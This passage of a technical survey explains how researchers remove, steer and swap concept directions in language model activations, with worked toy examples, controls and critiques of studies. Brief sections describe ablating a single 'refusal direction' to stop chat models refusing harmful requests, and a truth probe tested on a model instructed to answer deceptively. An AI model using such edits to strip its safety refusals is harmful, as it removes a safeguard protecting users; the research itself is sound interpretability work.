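*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related process in more recent models. In five of seven model families, layers tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers deleted a layer's entire contribution, the next layer could partly make up for it, especially early in the model. Removing one direction is a much smaller change, so we cannot infer from this result how often models compensate for the removal of a single concept.

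Researchers can prevent such recovery by removing the direction at every layer, and can check for it in later layers with new probes. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction at every layer of an 80-layer model, using the direction for a response pattern it calls derailing. In two tests of 50 prompts each, removal reduced the number of derailed answers from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed answers. The direction accounts for most of the behaviour but not all of it. Removing it changed every answer, including those that hadn't derailed.

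### When removal has a large effect

The opposite error is to delete something that merely correlates with the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) describes a classifier that predicts a person's profession and ignores gender. Suppose each activation has one number for profession and one for gender, and the classifier uses only the sign of the first. If two people with the same profession and different genders have the activations (1, 3) and (1, −3), the classifier treats them alike.

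If profession and gender are correlated in the probe's training data, the gender probe may have the slanted direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The component of (1, 3) along v is 3, so removing it leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The component of (1, −3) is −1.8, and removing it leaves (2.08, −1.56). The classifier now gets the first person's profession wrong and the second person's right. The removal made the classifier depend on gender, but someone who saw only the drop in accuracy would conclude that it had already used gender before the removal.

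Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe may use profession even when gender alone is enough for perfect accuracy. A probe trained to leave the widest gap between the classes uses a correlated feature whenever that feature helps with the examples closest to the boundary.

The researchers confirmed the problem with classifiers that had no opportunity to learn the concept. They trained one to judge whether two sentences contradict each other, using data in which the presence of negation words never varied. Removing negation should not have affected this classifier, but nullspace projection eventually reduced its accuracy to chance whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data used for the removal.

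LEACE doesn't solve this problem. It has to make the class means equal on every feature, so if profession differs between the genders on average, it removes that difference too. A better remedy is to fit the removal on a crossed design, with each profession equally common among men and women. The difference of means then contains only gender, and both activations in the example become (1, 0). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* discusses another option, SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that gives the same guarantee but preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label the researcher specifies.

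Several checks can expose such damage:

- Kumar and colleagues recommend testing the removal on a classifier known not to use the concept. Its output should stay the same.
- Removing random directions shows how much damage any removal of that size does. The random directions should match the concept's in variance as well as number, because most directions in a large model carry little variance. Jiang did this for single directions, and the matched random ones cost at most 0.4% of accuracy.
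- Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained only the output step. This restored most of the lost accuracy for five of the six properties, but with grammatical relations the model reached only 74%, so the removal had deleted other information as well.
- Performance on unrelated tasks should hold up. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE on three concepts in BERT and compared the effects across five tasks. The effects were specific to the intended concept in 8 of 11 checks.

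When a removal covers the whole model, doing more damage than a random removal may not be enough to show that the model needs the concept. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models, fitting each layer's removal after applying the earlier ones. The prediction loss of LLaMA-7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.69. In Pythia-12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 expected from predicting with token frequencies alone. Losing the distinction between nouns and verbs shouldn't make a model worse than that, so the removal must have disrupted other information too. A cruder removal method raised LLaMA-7B's loss to 3.24, so the apparent importance of parts of speech depends heavily on the method used.

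### Whether one direction is enough

Much of the careful work on removal uses BERT and other small models, but recent studies also find that a probe's direction can differ from the information a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. It compared two groups of features, those that match a truth probe's direction and those that strongly affect whether the model answers "true" or "false". Removing features that were only in the first group shifted the probe's score by 24%. Removing features in both groups shifted the score by only 5% but changed far more answers.

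This contrast is partly due to how the study chose the features, since those on both lists already had a strong estimated effect on the answer. Even so, removing them changed only 90 of 800 answers, 86 of them from "true" to "false". If the model had lost the distinction between truth and falsehood, it should have made errors in both directions, so this looks more like a change in its preferred answer.

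A concept can also remain decodable during training while the model comes to use it less. Wang and colleagues found that a Pythia model's loss was most sensitive to part-of-speech directions early in training, mainly between steps 64 and 1,000. The sensitivity later declined but never disappeared, and probes could still decode parts of speech. Sensitivity here measures the effect of small changes rather than complete removal.

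Some recent work still lacks the basic control of removing random directions for comparison. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found that removing the direction for one moral foundation, such as care or fairness, harmed text about that foundation more than text about the others. This difference is some evidence that the effect is specific, but the paper acknowledges the missing control and calls the result preliminary.

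The best-known claim that a single direction is enough comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which reported that removing one direction greatly reduced chat models' refusals of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals due to a lack of ability or an unclear request. In removal experiments, several components of refusal remained.

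*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when it no longer refuses it.

These findings are compatible with the original experiment. If a model refuses only when two signals together exceed a threshold, removing either one can stop the refusal. A successful removal can therefore show that the model needs something along that direction, but not that the direction contains the whole concept. The harmfulness result also shows that a model can stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful, so a researcher can't tell from the behaviour alone whether that representation is gone.

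## Testing whether the model responds to the direction: adding and swapping

Researchers can make a more specific prediction when they add a concept to a model's activations, or swap in its value from another input, than when they remove it. After removing a concept, they can predict only that the model will get worse at something, but swapping "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs let them predict a particular new answer. However, the predicted answer can also come from a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate. Adding a direction may also have no useful effect, even if researchers can use it to detect the concept well.

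### Adding a vector or swapping a component

Steering adds the same vector to the activations at the chosen layers and tokens:

h′ = h + αv.

If v has length one, the strength α is how far the activation moves along v. Typical activation lengths differ between models, so it is best to report α as a fraction of that length. A negative α moves the activation away from the concept.

Interchange moves each activation by a different amount, so that its component along v matches the component on another input, the source:

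h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v.

For the toy probe with v = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), the false statement about Paris has the activation (1.5, 0.5, 1), whose component along v is 1.5. The true statement about Rome has a component of 1/3. Replacing the Paris component with Rome's moves the Paris activation by 1/3 − 1.5 = −7/6 along v, to about (0.72, 0.89, 0.22). The probe's score falls from 2.5 to −1, the same as for the Rome sentence. This change in score follows from arithmetic alone, so we still need to test whether the model, continuing from the changed activation, now treats the Paris sentence as true.

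Steering with α = −7/6 would have had the same effect on this sentence, but it would push a sentence that is already true to a value that real sentences may never reach. Interchange uses only values that occur on real inputs and doesn't require choosing a strength. However, the model may never produce the swapped-in value together with the rest of the activation.

The spider-to-ant experiment exchanged two concepts that each have their own direction. If those directions overlap, simple projections count the shared part twice. The researchers therefore put the two directions in a matrix V, computed the coordinates c = V⁺h with its pseudoinverse V⁺, which corrects for the overlap, and set

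h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two coordinates.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search learns a direction from the effects of swaps. The researcher first writes a simple algorithm for the task, with an intermediate variable that the model might compute. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes the procedure as a rotation, z = Qh. The first k coordinates of z are meant to hold the variable, so the method replaces them with the source's, rotates back and lets the model continue. The algorithm determines the expected answer after the swap, and training adjusts Q to make the model give that answer as often as possible. With k = 1, this amounts to learning a single direction v for the interchange formula.

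The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the model and the algorithm. Researchers normally have to find the number of coordinates k by trial and error, but a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it along with the rotation.

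Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, applied the method to GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete a sentence in which Mary and John went to a store and John gave a bottle of milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". An earlier study had found that the model detects whether the repeated name came first or second and uses this to pick the other name. The learned direction should therefore encode the position of the repeated name. Swapping this value between two sentences that differ only in the order of the names should make the model answer "John". In the residual stream after layer 8, this happened in 74.8% of test pairs, which used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences.

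Even a perfect score does not show what the swapped part contains. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, found perfect alignments for two relations: whether two things are equal and whether one word's meaning entails another's. The representation of entailment consisted of smaller representations of the words' identities, and the swap worked because those identities determine the relation. The representation of equality did not break down in this way.

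### Controls

The same five controls apply to all three methods, with some differences in how to run them.

| Control | Steering | Interchange and distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Add random vectors of the same length | Move the activation equally far along random directions; for a learned direction, also repeat the search where the concept shouldn't be |
| Range of strengths | Try weak, strong and negative values of α | Move the component half the way, all the way and beyond |
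| Fluency | Rate the text and measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text | Check that the answer is still a sensible one for the question |
| Unrelated outputs | Run short versions of standard benchmarks | Ask about properties that the swap should leave alone |
| Exact prediction | State in advance which answers should change, and in which direction | State the new answer for every pair, and include pairs where nothing should change |

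A plain swap along a random direction is a poor control, because two activations usually differ very little along it. The random change to the activation has to be as large as the real one. Random directions are also too weak a control for a learned direction, because training can find an effective direction by searching thousands of dimensions. Makelov and colleagues found one in a layer's activations even after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers.

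Fluency and unrelated outputs matter because steering often makes a model worse in general. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a forum post, reports that this damage was often highly significant in its writers' own work, and that many steering papers underestimate it or don't measure it. Averages can also hide failures. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, all seven prompt types produced vectors that had a positive effect on average but the opposite of the intended effect on many individual examples. A study should therefore report how often the output moved in the predicted direction as well as the average change.

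### Which part of a concept vector changes the answer

Steering adds the whole concept vector, including any parts unrelated to the concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests which part matters, using vectors made with Lindsey's "Tell me about {concept}" recipe.

Gurnee and colleagues split each vector into a lens part and a remainder. The lens part is the closest approximation they could build from sixteen of the Jacobian lens's directions for single words. It held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance (its squared length).

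They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it in one word. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item in the category that was not among its ten most likely answers. They did this with each part of the concept vectors and with the lens directions for the two words, keeping all the changes the same size.

| What they swapped | New item reached the model's five most likely answers |
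|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| Lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

In these figures, a trial counts as a success if the new item is among the top five answers, so the model would have named it less often than this.

Giving both parts the same size also affects the comparison. The lens part has 6.5% of the squared length, which is about 25% of the length, while the remainder has about 97%, so equalizing them enlarges the lens part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore measures how effective each part is for its length, not its contribution to the whole vector's effect. Still, length alone doesn't explain the difference. In a second experiment, the researchers added each part to the activations on the user's message and asked the model which thought had been implanted. The remainder rarely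 produced the right report, even at several times the strength that worked for the lens part.

The remainder's small effect also seems to depend on the lens directions. When the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer, so that later layers couldn't write the concept back into them, the remainder's effect fell to zero in the naming task and to nearly zero in the other task.

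Treating the whole vector as the concept can therefore mislead. If the two parts are at right angles, as in a least-squares fit, deleting the lens part leaves a vector with a cosine of 0.97 to the original. The two vectors are almost identical by this usual measure of similarity, even though the new one lacks the part that best changes the model's answer. A score computed by projecting onto the whole vector also depends mostly on the remainder, which may hold incidental features such as the word's spelling.

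The remainder could also hold parts of the concept that the model uses without naming them, as it did with the past tense. The test favours the lens directions because they are defined by their effect on the words a model outputs, and the task was to output a word. A fairer test would swap the remainder in a task that depends on the concept but doesn't require the model to name it.

### Features behind a truth probe

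A sparse autoencoder offers another way to take a direction apart, because it describes each activation as a sum of a few features. If feature i has direction d_i and strength f_i on some input, a probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i).

*Decodability is Not Causality* examines a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B, using Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction and an autoencoder with 16,384 features. The model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The study ranked the features by their alignment with the probe (|w·d_i|) and, separately, by how much a small change in each one affects the answer. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, a small overlap but more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

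The study then removed groups of sixteen features and counted how many answers changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Most contribution to the score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| On both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most effect on the answer, from small changes | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

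Removing the features most aligned with the probe had little effect on the answer, although it took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features on both lists. This is because alignment doesn't measure how active a feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. Contribution accounts for strength as well, and removing the features that contributed most changed the score and the answers the most. Removing the entire truth direction changed 18.1% of the answers.

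The study's title overstates its results. The probe's direction does affect the model's answers, and so do the features that produce most of the probe's score. The results show only that a feature can't be judged by the probe's weights alone, and the paper acknowledges this narrower conclusion.

The weights can also be misleading because they depend on the penalty used to fit the probe. In the same study, logistic regression probes fitted with different penalties all had training accuracy between 98% and 100%, but their thirty most heavily weighted features changed almost completely. With the strongest penalty, the overlap with the unpenalised probe's top thirty was only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unless one formula and one penalty can be justified, there is no single list of features that "the truth probe" uses.

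### Features that raise a score and features that choose a word

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the computation backwards. They replaced the MLPs in two small models with transcoders, networks that rebuild an MLP's output as a sum of sparse features. For each prompt, they built one graph of the features that raised a probe's score and another of the features that raised the probability of the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph or in both. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

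| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, removing the features in the probe's graph alone cut the score by 60% without changing any next token. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing the output are separable computations.

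The last row weakens that conclusion. Removing the shared features lowered the truth score by 39 points, while removing those found only in the probe's graph lowered it by 12. This truth probe therefore depends mostly on features that also help to choose the next token. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is weaker for truth. It is absent in Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the features found only in the probe's graph left the truth score unchanged.

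The clean result for toxicity is also partly due to how the groups were formed. Features found only in the probe's graph are those that the tracing method classified as unimportant for the next token, so an unchanged next token mainly confirms that the tracing works. A model can also use a concept many words later. For example, a toxic quotation might not change the next token but still affect whether the model ends its reply with a warning.

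The graphs are most useful for showing what a probe detects. Two features in the first layer carried most of the toxicity signal. One responded to insults about intelligence and the other to slurs and strong expletives, so this probe depends heavily on vocabulary. For the reasoning probe, one feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the graphs of comparison prompts. It responded to a question format, choices such as "formal or casual", rather than to reasoning.

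### Errors that steering did not correct

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tests whether a probe that detects mistakes can help correct them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model answered that question correctly at least six times out of ten. A probe on the last token of the finished answer separated these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing the larger class gives 66.7%, so the result is modest, and the probe detected only 34% of the overthinking cases. A second probe separated overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

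Liu then steered the model on 1,273 new questions in 29 configurations, which used differences of means, probe weights, several layers at once and spaces of up to five directions. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering against the model's specific type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Steering along the direction from wrong answers in general towards correct ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

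The controls rule out some simple explanations for the null results. The same code could steer refusals, so the intervention worked. Ten random directions had almost no effect on accuracy. The vectors were strong enough to change 38–56% of the answers in the conditions that Liu examined in full, but they damaged more answers than they corrected. A test of a single configuration had only about a 20% chance of detecting an improvement of 2.5 points. Liu argues that 29 null results together make such an improvement extremely unlikely. But the results share a model and largely the same questions, so they are not independent, and small gains remain possible.

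One explanation for the failure is timing. The probe was only 54.4% accurate on the last token of the question, before the model had begun its answer, so the signal develops while the model writes. By the end, it may reflect a mistake the model has already made, and adding the average difference in activations between finished right and wrong answers wouldn't necessarily prevent that mistake. Vectors taken from the end of the question didn't help either, but as the probe's low accuracy there shows, they contained little information about the error.

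The task may also be unsuitable for a fixed vector. The right answer is A for one question and D for another, and adding the same vector to every activation can't specify which. With some of the vectors, the model's answers shifted towards a single option.

Liu favours a third explanation, that the direction overlaps with information the model needs for the task. Projecting out the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while projecting out random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu notes that accuracy would also fall if the direction were itself part of correct reasoning. A small nonlinear network that computed a separate change for each activation did raise accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. After so many attempts, a p-value of 0.025 is only tentative evidence that this method works.

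The correctness probe was still useful without steering. The model's accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3% when it answered only the 60% of questions on which the probe was most confident.

### A swap through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can produce exactly the predicted output along a direction that the model doesn't use. In their smallest example, a network turns a number x into three hidden channels and then back into x:

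h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

Channel 3 carries x to the output. Channel 1 also holds x but is disconnected from the output. Channel 2 is connected to the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Suppose the input is 1 and the source's input is 5. Their activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Along the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines channels 1 and 2, their components are 1/√2 and 5/√2. The swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), which gives

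h′ = (3, 2, 1), output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Swapping channel 3 gives the same output. Swapping channel 1 or channel 2 alone leaves the output at 1, because nothing downstream uses channel 1 and both inputs have zero in channel 2. Swapping their combination changes the output because the inputs differ in channel 1 and the swap writes half of that difference into channel 2.

Removing the direction wouldn't expose the problem. It is equivalent to a swap with a source value of zero, so it turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes 0, as if the network had lost x. The activation itself does look unusual, because channel 2 now holds a value that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with such departures from natural activations.

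Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Each MLP in this model computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations can't affect its output. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and compared it with the direction in the residual stream. The earlier study of the task had found that this MLP contributes little. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

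| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the MLP, swapping along one direction had a considerable effect, although swapping the whole activation had none. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so for the second check the researchers removed the part of the direction that the three most relevant attention heads can't read.

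In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test would also reject good directions. They apply the test to channel 3 of the small network. Only the component of an activation along (0, 2, 1) affects the output, so channel 3's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count channel 3 as an illusion.

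That calculation leaves the connected part at its length of 0.45, but the interchange formula requires a length of one. With that length, the output is 5 and channel 3 passes. The combination of channels 1 and 2 also passes, because its connected part points along (0, 2, 1) too. The test can't distinguish any directions in a network with a single output. It is informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

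The rest of the reply is stronger. In the MLP, the swap produced the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues take to mean that the search failed to find the variable. They also argue that the 47% figure can mislead, because the preference for the right name can halve without changing the answer, as when that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect is still significant for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. The two groups also disagree about a second experiment, which trained a direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction can succeed just by returning the source's answer, and they recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

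They also dispute the word "illusion". Natural variation in activations usually includes some directions that later layers ignore, and a network can compute the same thing in more than one way. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the small network's hidden layer makes the combined direction the one that carries the signal. In a transformer, this rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, so they still consider the distinction meaningful there.

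The example shows that an exact prediction isn't enough evidence for a direction found by optimising the output. The risk is smaller for probes, which mostly read the residual stream. Swapping the whole activation at the same place is a quick check. If that has no effect but swapping a single direction within it does, the direction probably works through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

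### One vector, four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions whether steering reveals what a direction means. He trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

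Both results contradict the common assumptions that a longer vector along a concept's direction represents more of that concept, and that the sum of two concept vectors represents both concepts together.

A nonlinear network can easily behave otherwise. Let s be the distance along v, and let r(s) be s when s is positive and 0 otherwise, a function that many networks use. Then

A = r(s) − 2r(s − 1) + r(s − 2)

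is 1 at s = 1 and 0 at s = 3. Replacing s with s − 2 throughout gives a second output, B, which is 0 at s = 1 and 1 at s = 3. Someone who steers only at strength 1 would call v the direction for A, and someone who steers only at strength 3 would call it the direction for B.

An obvious objection is that Hewitt trained his vectors to behave this way, whereas a difference of means comes from the model's ordinary activations. He replies that he sees no reason to call averages or autoencoder features more natural, and that trained vectors steer better. He asks anyone who thinks the distinction matters to define it precisely.

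If a vector was found by searching over thousands of numbers for one with a given effect, that effect is little evidence of what the vector represents, because the search selected for it. A vector computed from labelled prompts without regard to the output could have failed to steer the model, so its success is some evidence of what it represents. The evidence is stronger when scores measured without steering predict the size of the effect, as they did for the emotion vectors.

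Hewitt's examples show that success at one strength can't establish that a concept vector has only one meaning. They don't show that a typical vector has four, and Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear. A vector for a concept should have a graded effect of the same kind over a range of strengths that includes the values found on real inputs.

### Successful and failed interventions

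A successful intervention shows that the later layers can turn a change along the direction into the predicted output. How strongly it suggests that they do so on ordinary inputs depends on the experiment's setup. The evidence is strongest when the direction was computed without optimising the output, the change is no larger than the differences between real inputs, and the model gives a specific new answer on examples that weren't used to choose the direction. If the changed activations also resemble natural ones and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the intervention is unlikely to be working through a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Even then, the direction may represent something else that determines the concept in these examples, such as the identities of the words in the entailment task.

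A failed intervention is easier to overinterpret than a successful one, because it shows only that one direction, at particular layers, tokens and strengths, didn't produce the expected effect. As with removal, other copies of the concept or later layers may undo the change to the activations, or the model may use the concept in a nonlinear way. The failure counts against the direction only if the same code works for another concept and the change to the activations was as large as the natural differences between inputs. Swaps along a least-squares probe can be too small, because such a probe may point in a direction along which activations hardly vary.

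The concept must also imply one definite change that a single direction could make, such as replacing one birth decade with another or changing which of two names came first. "Answer this question correctly" doesn't imply one, because the required change differs from question to question. Liu's experiments are therefore good evidence against using a fixed vector to correct medical answers, but weak evidence about whether the model uses what the probe detects.
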